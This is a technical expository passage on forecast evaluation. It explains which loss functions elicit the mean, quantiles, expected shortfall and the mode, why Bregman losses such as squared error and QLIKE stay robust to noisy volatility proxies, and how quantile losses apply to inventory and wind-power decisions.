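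### Expected shortfall and the mode

Expected shortfall, or conditional value-at-risk, is the average outcome in the worst tail, such as the average of the worst 10% of costs. The longest 10% of the waiting times exceed log 10 ≈ 2.303 and last 3.303 on average.

The level sets of expected shortfall are not convex. For example, suppose one cost is always 1 and another is 2 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The worst 10% of the second cost is half 2s and half 0s, so both costs have an expected shortfall of 1. An equal mixture of the two is 2 with probability 0.025 and 1 with probability 0.5. Its worst 10% is one quarter 2s and three quarters 1s, so its expected shortfall is 1.25. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable relative to any class that contains all distributions on finitely many values, or all finite mixtures of continuous distributions with bounded range. He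 concluded that "it remains unclear how one might assess and compare CVaR forecasts".

If the outcome is a count, the loss that equals 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a correct one is strictly consistent for the mode, because its expected value for a forecast x is 1 − P(Y = x). If the outcome is continuous, every forecast is wrong with probability 1, so this loss can't distinguish between forecasts. Setting the loss to 1 only for errors larger than a tolerance c changes the target to the midpoint of the interval of length 2c most likely to contain the outcome. For the waiting times, that interval runs from 0 to 2c, so the optimal forecast is c, while the mode is 0.

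Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode is not elicitable relative to the class of all distributions with a density, so no loss function is strictly consistent for the mode across that class. His proof used densities with a tall, narrow peak that holds almost no probability. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves the same for continuous densities with a single peak, so the result can't be dismissed as depending on contrived densities.

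The proof that the mode is not elicitable starts from the uniform distribution on an interval containing two points x₁ and x₂. A density very close to the uniform one can peak at x₁, and another can peak at x₂. Under a strictly consistent loss, x₁ is the better forecast in the first case and x₂ in the second. As the two densities approach the uniform one, both inequalities still hold, at least weakly, in the limit, so x₁ and x₂ must have equal expected loss under the uniform distribution. This is true for every interval that contains both points. The proof then shows that the loss must be the same for all forecasts at almost every outcome, which contradicts strict consistency. A similar argument shows that the mode has no identification function.

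The mode has convex level sets, since any mixture of two densities that both peak at t also peaks at t. It was the first target known to satisfy this condition without being elicitable. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues doesn't apply to it because the mode isn't continuous. A tiny change to a nearly flat density can move the peak a long way. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) lists certain properties of a distribution's extreme tail as another exception.

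These impossibility results do not hold for small enough classes of distributions. If every distribution in the class is symmetric with a single peak and a finite variance, squared error elicits the mode as well as the mean. But comparing mode forecasts this way relies on symmetry and goes wrong when the distributions are skewed.

### Eliciting two numbers at once

The variance becomes elicitable when the forecaster reports it together with the mean. Let m be her mean and v her variance, and use the loss

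L(m, v, y) = (m − y)²/v² − 2/v.

The mean and variance are jointly elicitable. For forecasts m of the mean and v > 0 of the variance, the score (y − m)²/v² − 2/v has expected value (σ² + (m − μ)²)/v² − 2/v, where μ and σ² are the true mean and variance. For any v, this is smallest at m = μ, and with m = μ it is smallest at v = σ². More generally, Osband showed that a one-to-one transformation of an elicitable target is also elicitable. The mean and the second moment E[Y²] are both averages, so they are jointly elicitable, and they determine the mean and variance one-to-one.

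Such a loss ranks pairs of mean and variance forecasts, not the variance forecasts alone. For the waiting times, suppose Ann reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and Bea reports a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25. Only Ann's variance is correct. Yet Ann's expected loss is 1.25 − 2 = −0.75 and Bea's is 0.64 − 1.6 = −0.96, so Bea wins because her mean is better.

For expected shortfall the right partner is the quantile where the tail begins. Let q be the forecast of the 90% quantile, s the forecast of the average of the worst 10%, and

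B(q, y) = q + max(y − q, 0)/0.1.

The expected value of B is smallest when q is the 90% quantile, and this minimum is the expected shortfall (ES). For positive outcomes, the loss B(q, y)/s + log s is strictly consistent for the pair of quantile and ES. For any s > 0, the best q is the quantile, because it minimises the expected value of B. The expected loss is then ES/s + log s, which is smallest at s = ES. When outcomes can be negative, the loss e⁻ˢ(B(q, y) − s − 1) works in the same way.

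For the waiting times, the correct pair (2.303, 3.303) has an expected loss of 1 + log 3.303 = 2.195. A forecaster who confuses the two and reports 2.303 for both has a higher expected loss of 3.303/2.303 + log 2.303 = 2.268.

Fissler and Ziegel gave the first full proof that this pair is elicitable, for distributions with a finite mean and a unique quantile at the chosen level. The result was surprising because Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation*, had conjectured that every elicitable pair is a one-to-one transformation of targets that are elicitable separately. This pair is not such a transformation, unlike the mean and variance. Acerbi and Székely had proposed a loss for the pair in 2014, but they showed only that the correct values locally minimize its expected value.

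The variance is the smallest possible expected squared error, and expected shortfall is the smallest possible expected value of the outcome plus a multiple of the quantile loss. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, proved that any target of this form, the minimum expected value of a strictly consistent loss, is elicitable together with the forecast that attains the minimum. That forecast is the mean for the variance and the quantile for expected shortfall. The mode has no such representation, and Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that it can't be computed from any set of elicitable numbers that also has an identification function.

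### Losses that use several outcomes

Another repair keeps the single-number forecast but has the evaluator collect more data. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, the variance is the average of ½(Y₁ − Y₂)². The loss

(v − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

is then squared error for an ordinary mean, and it is strictly consistent for the variance when the fourth moment is finite. The proof of convex level sets breaks down here because the expected loss under a mixture is no longer a weighted average of two expected losses: one draw may come from F₀ and the other from F₁.

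Casalaina-Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, introduced losses that compare a forecast with several outcomes at once. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, applied them to measures of inequality. The Gini deviation is half the average absolute difference between two random incomes, and they generalise it to the average range of n random incomes divided by n. Because this is an average over n draws, a loss with n outcomes elicits it. Such a loss also elicits the corresponding Gini coefficient, which is the deviation divided by the mean.

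This requires more than one outcome from the same distribution, which is not always available. An insurer may have thousands of policyholders with nearly identical characteristics, but tomorrow's rainfall in one town is observed only once. Treating two days as draws from one distribution brings back the mixing problem, because if their means differ, ½(y₁ − y₂)² reflects that difference as well as the variance.

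### Targets that can be checked but not ranked

When the target is a single number, an evaluator can usually turn an identification function into a loss by integrating it. When the target has several numbers, the scores must be the partial derivatives of one loss, so the derivative of the first score with respect to the second forecast must equal the derivative of the second score with respect to the first. Sometimes no choice of the matrix h satisfies this condition. The target then has no consistent loss, although its forecasts can still be checked for calibration.

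Skewness depends on the third central moment, E[(Y − μ)³], which is 2 for the waiting times. An evaluator can check forecasts m of the mean and c of this moment by testing whether y − m and (y − m)³ − c both average zero, but the pair (m, c) is not elicitable. Jia (2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved that a forecaster must report at least n numbers for a loss to elicit the nth central moment, and that n suffice. For n = 3, the averages of Y, Y² and Y³ are enough. The mean and the nth central moment together need only two identifying equations for any n, so the gap between the numbers reported and the equations needed grows without limit.

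Jia's theorem applies to losses that use one outcome at a time and to reports that have an identification function. The reports need an identification function because a single real number can in principle encode an entire distribution in its digits. The loss need not be smooth, and the class of distributions need only be closed under mixing and have enough variety in its first n moments.

Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, found averages that no loss can elicit. The outcomes are compositions, which are lists of positive shares that sum to 1, such as the market shares of three firms. The average of two compositions depends on the definition of a straight line between them. The table shows three averages of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

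| Average | Result | Position α |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | (0.350, 0.300, 0.350) | −1 |
| Fréchet mean | (0.332, 0.335, 0.332) | 0 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 | (0.310, 0.380, 0.310) | 1 |

The Fréchet mean lies halfway along the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, 2 arccos(Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), in which a shift of one percentage point is larger when the share is small. Navas places the three averages in a continuous family indexed by α. Each average has an identification function that takes the place of the error x − y and gives the initial direction of the "straight" path from the forecast to the outcome.

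At α = −1 and α = 1 there are families of consistent losses, as there are for the mean of an ordinary number. At α = 0 there is essentially one, half the squared Fisher–Rao distance. With at least three categories, no loss smooth enough for Osband's principle to apply is consistent for any other α between −1 and 1. The curvature of the space forces h to be a constant multiple of one particular matrix, and for these values of α that choice does not give the derivatives of any loss.

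An evaluator can still test forecasts of these in-between averages for calibration, but she has no consistent loss of this kind for ranking them. For the Fréchet mean she has no choice of loss, so all consistent comparisons of two forecasters agree, whereas for the ordinary mean they can disagree.

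## Squared error and the other losses that target the mean

Infinitely many losses are consistent for the mean. Squared error is the most widely used, and its expected value has a simple form that generalizes to the others.

### Squared error and distance from the mean

Let μ be the mean of Y. The error x − Y is the sum of x − μ and μ − Y. When we square this sum and take the average, the cross term 2(x − μ)(μ − Y) drops out because μ − Y averages zero. What remains is

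E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)².

The variance is the same for every forecast, so expected squared error ranks constant forecasts by their distance from the mean, whether they are above or below it. Forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 therefore tied for the waiting times, at 1 + 0.25 each.

Most forecasters change their number from case to case. Let m be the mean of Y given everything that any of the competing forecasters knew in a particular case. The same steps give

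E[(x − Y)²] = E[(m − Y)²] + E[(x − m)²].

None of the forecasters could have avoided the first term. The second is the forecaster's average squared distance from m. In the earlier example with a tip about short and long waits, the first term is 0.520. The forecaster who always says 1 misses m by 0.693 every time, which adds 0.480 to her average squared error. An evaluator never observes m, but comparing average squared errors still amounts to comparing these distances.

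### Savage's theorem

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage identified all the losses that are consistent for the mean. Each comes from a convex function φ through the formula

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

On a graph of φ, the loss is the height of the curve above its tangent at the forecast x, measured at the outcome y. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast equals the outcome. These are the Bregman losses, named after Lev Bregman, who worked with distances of this form in the 1960s.

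Gneiting states the theorem for losses that are never negative, are zero for a perfect forecast, are continuous in the forecast, and have a score that is continuous wherever forecast and outcome differ. Such a loss is consistent for the mean, relative to all distributions with a bounded range, if and only if it is a Bregman loss. If φ is strictly convex, the Bregman loss is strictly consistent for every distribution under which Y and φ(Y) both have finite means. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) also proves, under mild conditions, that no other losses are consistent for the mean.

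Osband's principle, with h(x) = φ″(x), explains both halves of this result. The derivative of a Bregman loss with respect to x is φ″(x)(x − y), and integrating the h of any smooth consistent loss twice gives a φ that produces the loss. Diebold (2014) derives the formula in the same way, starting from the requirement that only the mean satisfies the loss's first-order condition.

The split into variance and squared distance also carries over. Averaging the formula over Y gives E[φ(Y)] − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x). At x = μ this is E[φ(Y)] − φ(μ), which no forecast can undercut. Subtracting the two leaves

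E[L(x, Y)] − E[L(μ, Y)] = φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x) = L(x, μ).

The excess loss of a forecast is the loss it would have if the outcome were exactly the mean. For squared error, φ(z) = z², the excess is (x − μ)² and the unavoidable part of the expected loss is the variance of the outcome.

The table lists five members of the family. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, give the first four and note that each is, apart from constants, the negative log-likelihood of a familiar distribution with mean x. The table omits terms that depend only on the outcome, except in squared error and the exponential loss, where they are harmless.

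| φ(z) | Loss | Outcomes | Matching likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| z² | (x − y)² | any | normal, known variance |
| −log z | y/x + log x | zero or positive | exponential |
| z log z − z | x − y log x | zero or positive | Poisson |
| z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z) | −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x) | between 0 and 1 | Bernoulli |
| (2/a²)eᵃᶻ | (2/a²)(eᵃʸ − eᵃˣ) − (2/a)eᵃˣ(y − x) | any | none of these |

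The Bernoulli row is for events that either happen (y = 1) or don't (y = 0). The mean of y is the probability of the event, so the losses that suit probability forecasts of such events are also Bregman losses. Squared error for these forecasts is known in meteorology as the Brier score.

Fitting a Poisson model by maximum likelihood minimises a Bregman loss. Someone who fits one to the cost of insurance claims will therefore estimate the mean correctly in large samples if her formula for the mean is right, even though costs do not follow the Poisson distribution.

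### QLIKE

The second row of the table is QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood, which is a standard loss for forecasts of financial volatility. With the terms in y restored, it reads

L(x, y) = y/x − log(y/x) − 1.

This loss depends on the forecast and outcome only through their ratio, so a forecast of 2 for an outcome of 1 gives the same loss as a forecast of 200 for an outcome of 100. Forecasting half the outcome gives a loss of 0.307, and forecasting double gives 0.193.

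The short form y/x + log x is defined when the outcome is zero, as *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (2026) notes. A share that closes at the previous day's price has a squared return of exactly zero, and the long form would then require the logarithm of zero. Both forms give the same loss differences, but *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) warns against mixing their averages or percentages. In the waiting-time example, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss 0.307 higher than a forecast of 1 under either form. That is 53% higher under the long form (0.884 against 0.577) but 31% higher under the short form (1.307 against 1).

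*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) evaluates daily forecasts of the variance of returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the end of 2021. It compares HAR, a linear regression that uses data on trading within the day, with GARCH, a standard model that updates its forecast from past returns. HAR had the lower average QLIKE loss, 1.775 against 2.522 for GARCH, although a test rejected calibration for HAR and not for GARCH. Decomposing the loss into uncertainty, miscalibration and resolution explains why. HAR's miscalibration added only 0.034 to its loss, while its resolution, which reduces the loss, was 6.732 against 5.951 for GARCH.

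### The exponential family

The last row of the table is a family of losses that Patton uses to study how Bregman losses differ. Its parameter a can be any number except zero, and the loss approaches squared error as a approaches zero. Because φ″(x) = 2eᵃˣ, a positive a puts more weight on errors at high forecasts, and a negative a puts more on errors at low ones.

The expected loss is finite only if eᵃʸ has a finite mean, so the allowed values of a depend on the distribution. For the waiting times, a must be less than 1.

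The next table gives the penalty for forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 when the outcome is 1. The excess loss formula implies that these penalties are also the excess expected losses for any outcome with mean 1, including the waiting times.

| Loss | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| QLIKE | 0.307 | 0.072 |
| Exponential, a = −1 | 0.129 | 0.066 |
| Exponential, a = 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.488 |

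With this family, the choice of units can change which forecast wins. Suppose two forecasters predict waits of 0.6 and 1.5 hours. With a = −1 their excess losses are 0.077 and 0.066, so the forecast of 1.5 wins. If the evaluator converts the figures to days and keeps a = −1, the forecast of 0.6 hours wins, because the numbers are then so small that the loss is almost squared error. Patton showed in his work on volatility that this can't happen with a homogeneous loss, one for which multiplying forecast and outcome by the same constant multiplies the penalty by a power of that constant. Squared error, QLIKE and the Poisson loss (with its terms in y restored) are all homogeneous. For positive outcomes, the only other homogeneous Bregman losses are those with φ(z) proportional to another power, zᵇ.

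### How an asymmetric loss can reward the mean

Bregman losses can be asymmetric, but the optimal forecast under them is always the mean. Patton points out that they are therefore counterexamples to what economists have generally assumed, that a forecaster with an asymmetric loss should move her forecast away from the mean, towards the side where errors are penalised less. Under QLIKE, for example, when the outcome is 1, the loss from a forecast of 0.5 is about four times the loss from a forecast of 1.5, but the optimal forecast for a variable with mean 1 is still exactly 1.

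These losses target the mean because their score, φ″(x)(x − y), weights the error by φ″(x), which depends on the forecast x and not on the outcome y. Outcomes above and below a given forecast therefore get the same weight, and the average score is zero only where the errors average to zero. Asymmetric squared error weights the two sides differently.

A loss called Linex makes the contrast sharper, because it is so close to the exponential family. It was proposed by Hal Varian in 1974 and is

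e^(a(y − x)) − a(y − x) − 1.

The optimal forecast under Linex loss is (1/a) log E[eᵃʸ], which depends on the whole distribution. For the waiting times with a = 0.5, it is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. Multiplying Linex loss by (2/a²)eᵃˣ, which depends only on the forecast x, gives the exponential Bregman loss, and the optimal forecast becomes the mean, 1.

Bregman losses need not be convex in the forecast either. QLIKE is concave once the forecast exceeds twice the outcome, so the loss rises more and more slowly as the forecast increases further. A non-convex expected loss could have a false minimum, as in the earlier example of e²/(1 + e²). A Bregman loss with strictly convex φ avoids this because the derivative of its expected loss changes sign only at the mean.

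### Why Huber, log-cosh and absolute error do not fit

Squared error is, up to a constant multiple, the only Bregman loss that is a function of the error x − y alone. If a loss depends only on the error, so does its score, φ″(x)(x − y). The score therefore stays the same when the forecast varies and the error is fixed at a nonzero value, so φ″ is constant and φ is quadratic. By a similar argument, if a Bregman loss depends only on the ratio y/x, then φ″(x) is proportional to 1/x², which leaves only QLIKE.

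Savage also proved that squared error is the only symmetric Bregman loss, in the sense that exchanging forecast and outcome leaves the penalty unchanged. Setting L(x, y) = L(y, x) in the formula gives

φ(y) − φ(x) = ½(φ′(x) + φ′(y))(y − x).

For this to hold between every pair of points, φ′ has to be a straight line, which again makes φ quadratic.

Absolute error, Huber loss and log-cosh depend only on the forecast error, and none is a multiple of squared error, so by Savage's theorem they aren't consistent for the mean in general. An evaluator who uses one of them to compare mean forecasts is relying on some property of the distribution.

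Symmetry is the property that usually allows other losses to target the mean. If every distribution under consideration is known to be continuous and symmetric with a finite variance, the mean and median coincide. Patton shows that any weighted average of a Bregman loss and a loss consistent for the median, such as half squared error plus half absolute error, then has the mean as its optimal forecast. This result does not apply to waiting times, rainfall or squared returns, whose distributions are not symmetric.

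### Outcomes measured with noise

Sometimes the evaluator never learns the outcome exactly. Government statisticians revise their estimates of economic growth for years, and rain gauges miss some of the rain. The extreme case is the volatility of a share price. Suppose that, given what was known the evening before, a day's return r has mean zero and variance σ². Nobody observes σ², even afterwards, so the evaluator uses the squared return r² as a stand-in, called a proxy. Its mean is σ², but it can be far from σ² on any one day.

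Under a Bregman loss, the difference between the losses of two forecasts x₁ and x₂ is

L(x₁, y) − L(x₂, y) = A + By, with B = φ′(x₂) − φ′(x₁),

where A also depends only on the two forecasts. The term φ(y), the only one that is not linear in the outcome, has cancelled. The expected loss difference is therefore A + B E[Y], and any proxy with the same mean gives the same answer. This mean must match given everything the forecasters knew when they issued their forecasts, since A and B change from case to case.

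For example, let σ² = 1 and let the return be normally distributed. One forecaster says 1, which is right, and another says 0.5.

| Loss | Forecast 1 against σ² | Forecast 0.5 against σ² | Forecast 1 against r² | Forecast 0.5 against r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0.250 | 2.000 | 2.250 |
| QLIKE | 0 | 0.307 | 1.270 | 1.577 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0.500 | 0.968 | 0.858 |

The noise raises every average loss, but under squared error and QLIKE it raises both forecasters' losses equally. Under absolute error, the wrong forecast has the lower average loss, and more data would only make the evaluator more confident in that ranking.

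Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, calls a loss robust if the expected ranking of any two forecasts is the same with the true variance as with any unbiased proxy. He proved that, under regularity conditions, the robust losses are exactly those of the Bregman form. In a working paper of the same title, first circulated in 2004, he examined nine losses from the volatility literature and found that only squared error and QLIKE were robust. Under some of the others, the optimal forecast can be far from the true variance when returns are normal and the proxy is the squared return.

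| Loss | Optimal forecast, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| Squared error, QLIKE | 1 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 0.28 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 |
| Squared error on square roots | 0.64 |
| Squared relative error, (x − y)²/x² | 3 |

Returns with fatter tails than the normal distribution widen the range further. Patton thinks this explains why applied studies that used several of these losses kept finding that the best forecast depended on the loss.

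He also gives a rule for the direction of the distortion. Noise in y changes the expected loss by roughly half the variance of the noise times ∂²L/∂y², the curvature of the loss in the outcome. If that curvature increases with the forecast, as it does for squared error on logarithms or square roots, noise adds more to the expected loss of high forecasts and the optimal forecast is too low. If the curvature decreases with the forecast, as it does for squared relative error, the optimal forecast is too high. For a Bregman loss the curvature is φ″(y), which doesn't depend on the forecast, so the noise doesn't shift the optimal forecast.

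A better proxy, such as realised variance (the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day), shrinks the distortion. In a simple model with constant volatility during the day, the optimal forecast under squared error on square roots rises from 0.64σ² to about 0.96σ² when the proxy uses 13 half-hourly returns, and to 0.99σ² with 78 five-minute returns. But reliable five-minute prices exist only for heavily traded assets.

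### Only the mean survives the noise

Patton took the mean as the target. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, left the target open and asked which losses, for which targets, are robust to replacing the outcome with an unbiased proxy. They call a loss "ordering robust" if the proxy preserves the ranking of forecasts, and "exactly robust" if it also preserves the size of the expected loss difference. Both classes consist of the Bregman losses, and the mean is the only target that either class allows.

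Errors that leave the mean unchanged can still shift the median. Suppose a clerk records each waiting time an hour too long or an hour too short, with equal probability. The mean of the recorded waits is still 1 hour, but their median rises from 0.693 to 1.127, so absolute error against the clerk's records would favour a forecast of 1 over the true median. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that a proxy for comparing quantile forecasts must have the same distribution as the outcome. They therefore doubt the rankings in several published studies that used absolute error on inflation, economic growth or volatility. They remark that this reverses the usual lesson of statistics, that the median is more robust than the mean.

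Targets built from several averages are a partial exception, if the proxy meets a stronger condition. Holzmann and colleagues (2021) extended the result to other moments and to ratios of moments in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*. For example, the loss y(x − y)² targets E[Y²]/E[Y]. Its loss differences are linear in y and y², so a proxy that matches the means of both is sufficient.

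Noise in the proxy makes the difference between two forecasts harder to detect, even when it leaves the expected difference unchanged. The variance of A + By is B² times the variance of the proxy. In the example with σ² = 1, the squared-error difference between the two forecasts averages 0.25. With squared returns as the proxy, its standard deviation is 1.41, and the evaluator would need about 128 days for the average difference to be twice its standard error. With 78 five-minute returns a day, the standard deviation falls to 0.16 and two days would be enough. Hoga and Dimitriadis found the same pattern with American economic growth. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be more accurate than those made two or four quarters ahead, and the evidence that they are was stronger when the growth figure combined spending and income data than when it used spending data alone.

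All of this depends on the proxy being unbiased, and choosing QLIKE does not make the proxy unbiased. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, argue that realised variance, the usual proxy, is probably biased. In the example above, the ranking would reverse under squared error if the proxy averaged less than 0.75 instead of 1, and under QLIKE if it averaged less than 0.693. Both of the 2026 volatility papers mentioned earlier use QLIKE with proxies built from daily price ranges, but for the same reason they do not claim robustness for the true variance.

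*Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat, 2020) objects to relying on robust losses alone because two of them can rank the same forecasts in contradictory ways.

### What squared error costs

Squared error is sensitive to extreme outcomes. Suppose someone had mistyped the longest of the five waits in the first section, 2.6, as 26. The difference in squared error between the forecasts of 0.693 and 1 for that wait would rise from 1.08 to 15.4. The difference in absolute error would stay at 0.307, however large the mistyped value.

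Other Bregman losses don't remove this problem, because the difference between two forecasts' losses is always linear in the outcome. Under QLIKE, the same typing error raises the difference from 0.78 to 11.1. Any loss that is consistent for the mean must be sensitive to the size of extreme outcomes, because the mean itself depends on that size. Researchers who worried that a few turbulent days were driving their volatility comparisons often switched to absolute error. This gave the advantage to forecasters who reported less than half the variance, as the table of optimal forecasts shows.

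Bregman losses differ in how much weight they give each case. Suppose a forecaster overstates the variance by 20% on both a calm day, forecasting 1.2 when it is 1, and a crisis day, forecasting 60 when it is 50. Her excess squared error is 0.04 on the calm day and 100 on the crisis day, so one such crisis day counts as much as 2,500 calm ones. Under QLIKE, her excess loss is 0.016 on both days. An evaluator who cares about proportional accuracy therefore has a good reason to prefer QLIKE here, and it also targets the mean.

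QLIKE has a weakness at low forecasts. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) describes it as far more sensitive than squared error to forecasts that are much too low and less sensitive to those that are much too high. If the outcome is 1, a forecast of 0.01 gives a QLIKE loss of 94, against 0.98 under squared error. QLIKE is undefined for forecasts of zero or below, which is a problem for statistical models that can produce negative variances. *Information Flow and Market Risk* raises any volatility forecast below one millionth to that level and records each change, since the choice of floor can affect the average loss.

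Expected squared error is also finite only when the variance is, as the waiting time with density 2/y³ and mean 2 showed in the previous section. Forecasts can still be compared when the variance is infinite, because the loss difference A + By has a finite mean whenever Y does. For that waiting time, the squared error of a forecast of 3 minus that of a forecast of 2 is 5 − 2y. This averages 1, so the forecast of 2 wins in the long run. But the difference has infinite variance, so its average converges slowly and the usual standard errors are invalid.

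The requirement is stricter for volatility forecasts because the outcome is already a squared return, so its variance involves fourth powers of returns. When the forecasts also rise and fall with volatility, the squared-error difference has the scale of a variance squared, and its own variance involves eighth powers. Fat-tailed returns may not have finite averages of such high powers. QLIKE divides each squared return by its forecast, so the variance of the QLIKE difference depends mainly on fourth powers of returns scaled by their volatility.

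## Absolute error and the losses that target the median and other quantiles

Every loss that targets the mean is sensitive to the size of extreme outcomes, whereas under absolute error the best forecast depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side of it.

Under absolute error, the single number that best fits the five waits from the first section (0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.6) is 0.7, the middle value. A forecast of 1 has three waits below it and two above. Lowering it by 0.1 brings it closer to three waits and further from two, so the total error falls by 0.1. Lowering it further keeps reducing the error until the forecast reaches 0.7. Only which side of the forecast each wait falls on affects this result, so the best forecast would still be 0.7 if the longest wait were 26.

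The score of absolute error, which is always +1 or −1, does this counting. If F(x) is the probability that Y is at most x, the average score for a continuous outcome is 2F(x) − 1, which is zero at the median m. Adding up this slope from m to another forecast x gives the excess expected loss,

E|x − Y| − E|m − Y| = ∫ₘˣ (2F(t) − 1) dt.

Under absolute error, the excess depends on how much probability lies between the forecast and the median, whereas under squared error it was the squared distance from the mean for any distribution. For the waiting times, a forecast 0.4 below the median has an excess of 0.092 and one 0.4 above it has 0.070, because short waits are more common than long ones.

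### Unequal weights and the stocking problem

The quantile loss, also called pinball or check loss, weights the two sides differently. For a level α between 0 and 1,

L(x, y) = α(y − x) when y > x, and (1 − α)(x − y) when y ≤ x.

At α = ½ it is half the absolute error. The score is −α when the forecast is too low and 1 − α when it is too high, so the average score is

(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α,

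which is zero at the α-quantile.

Suppose a shop must order stock before it knows the day's demand. Each crate it runs short costs 3 and each crate left over costs 1. This cost is four times the quantile loss with α = 0.75, so the best order is the 75% quantile of demand. Raising an order of x crates slightly saves 3 per extra crate if demand exceeds x and wastes 1 per extra crate if it doesn't. If F is the distribution function of demand, the expected saving equals the expected waste when 3(1 − F(x)) = F(x), which again gives F(x) = 0.75. In general, α is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs.

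If demand follows the exponential distribution with mean 1 and the shop can order part of a crate, the expected cost of ordering x is x − 1 + 4e⁻ˣ.

| Order | Chance of running short | Expected cost of leftovers | Expected cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 (median) | 50% | 0.193 | 1.500 | 1.693 |
| 1 (mean) | 37% | 0.368 | 1.104 | 1.472 |
| 1.386 (75% quantile) | 25% | 0.636 | 0.750 | 1.386 |

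A shop that picked its forecaster by absolute error and ordered the amount she forecast would pay 22% more than necessary. Choosing by either squared or absolute error would lead it to order too little. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (2019) notes more generally that inventory forecasts need not be optimal for either the mean or the median.

Counting how often losses exceed a quantile forecast gives little information at extreme levels. Banks forecast the 99% quantile of each day's loss, and Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, point out that losses exceed a correct forecast on only about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. If days are independent, a correct forecast would have four or fewer exceedances in 89% of years. A forecast with twice the correct exceedance rate would still have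 four or fewer in 44% of years. Chen and Zhou therefore pool the counts over many assets. They use overlapping groups because, in a single total, too many exceedances for one asset could cancel too few for another.

### All the losses that target a quantile

The quantile loss assumes that the cost of an error is proportional to its size. Gneiting, in *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, describes a wind farm for which it is not. The power that the farm generates rises with the cube of the wind speed up to a limit and then stays flat. If the wind is stronger than forecast, the operator sells the surplus power at a loss, and if it is weaker, the operator buys the deficit on the spot market. Either way the cost depends on the error in power. If g(y) is the power at wind speed y, the loss is

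L(x, y) = α(g(y) − g(x)) when y > x, and (1 − α)(g(x) − g(y)) when y ≤ x.

The slope of the average score is now g′(x)(F(x) − α). The factor g′(x) depends only on the forecast, so the best forecast of the wind speed is still its α-quantile. The operator needs to know the ratio of the two costs but not the shape of the power curve.

Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) showed that, under the same smoothness conditions as in Savage's theorem for the mean, a loss is consistent for the α-quantile, relative to all distributions with a bounded range, if and only if it has the form above for some nondecreasing function g. Gneiting calls these losses generalised piecewise linear, because they are piecewise linear after g is applied to both the forecast and the outcome.

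If g is strictly increasing, the loss is strictly consistent for every distribution under which g(Y) has a finite mean. In Gneiting's wind farm example, g is not strictly increasing because the power levels off at 20 metres per second, so forecasts of 22 and 25 imply the same power and always receive the same loss.

Quantiles are elicitable relative to all distributions on an interval, including those without a finite mean, because the evaluator can choose a bounded g, such as g(x) = x/(1 + x) for positive outcomes. For example, a waiting time with density 1/y² for y ≥ 1 has median 2 and an infinite mean. Every forecast has infinite expected absolute error, but the expected loss with this g is finite and smallest at 2. Absolute error can still compare two forecasts here, because their absolute errors on any one case differ by at most the distance between the forecasts.

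### Why logarithms leave the median alone

As an earlier section showed, absolute error on logarithms still targets the median, while squared error on logarithms targets the geometric mean, which is 0.561 for the waiting times. The median remains the target because taking logarithms keeps each outcome on the same side of the forecast, so the numbers of outcomes above and below it don't change. Half the absolute error on logarithms is the Thomson–Saerens form with g(x) = log x and α = ½.

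The forecast that minimizes expected squared error balances the sizes of the errors above and below it, and taking logarithms changes those sizes. The table gives the expected losses of the two forecasters from the first section.

| Loss | Forecast 1 (mean) | Forecast 0.693 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.000 | 1.094 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 1.978 | 1.689 |
| Absolute error | 0.736 | 0.693 |
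| Absolute error on logarithms | 1.016 | 0.968 |

Taking logarithms reverses the result under squared error but leaves the winner unchanged under absolute error. The winner also stays the same for other quantiles and other strictly increasing transformations, such as square roots.

### When absolute error can stand in for a comparison of means

Evaluators who switch from squared to absolute error because of extreme outcomes still target the mean if, in every case, the outcome's mean and median are equal given what each forecaster knew. They are always equal when the predictive distributions are symmetric.

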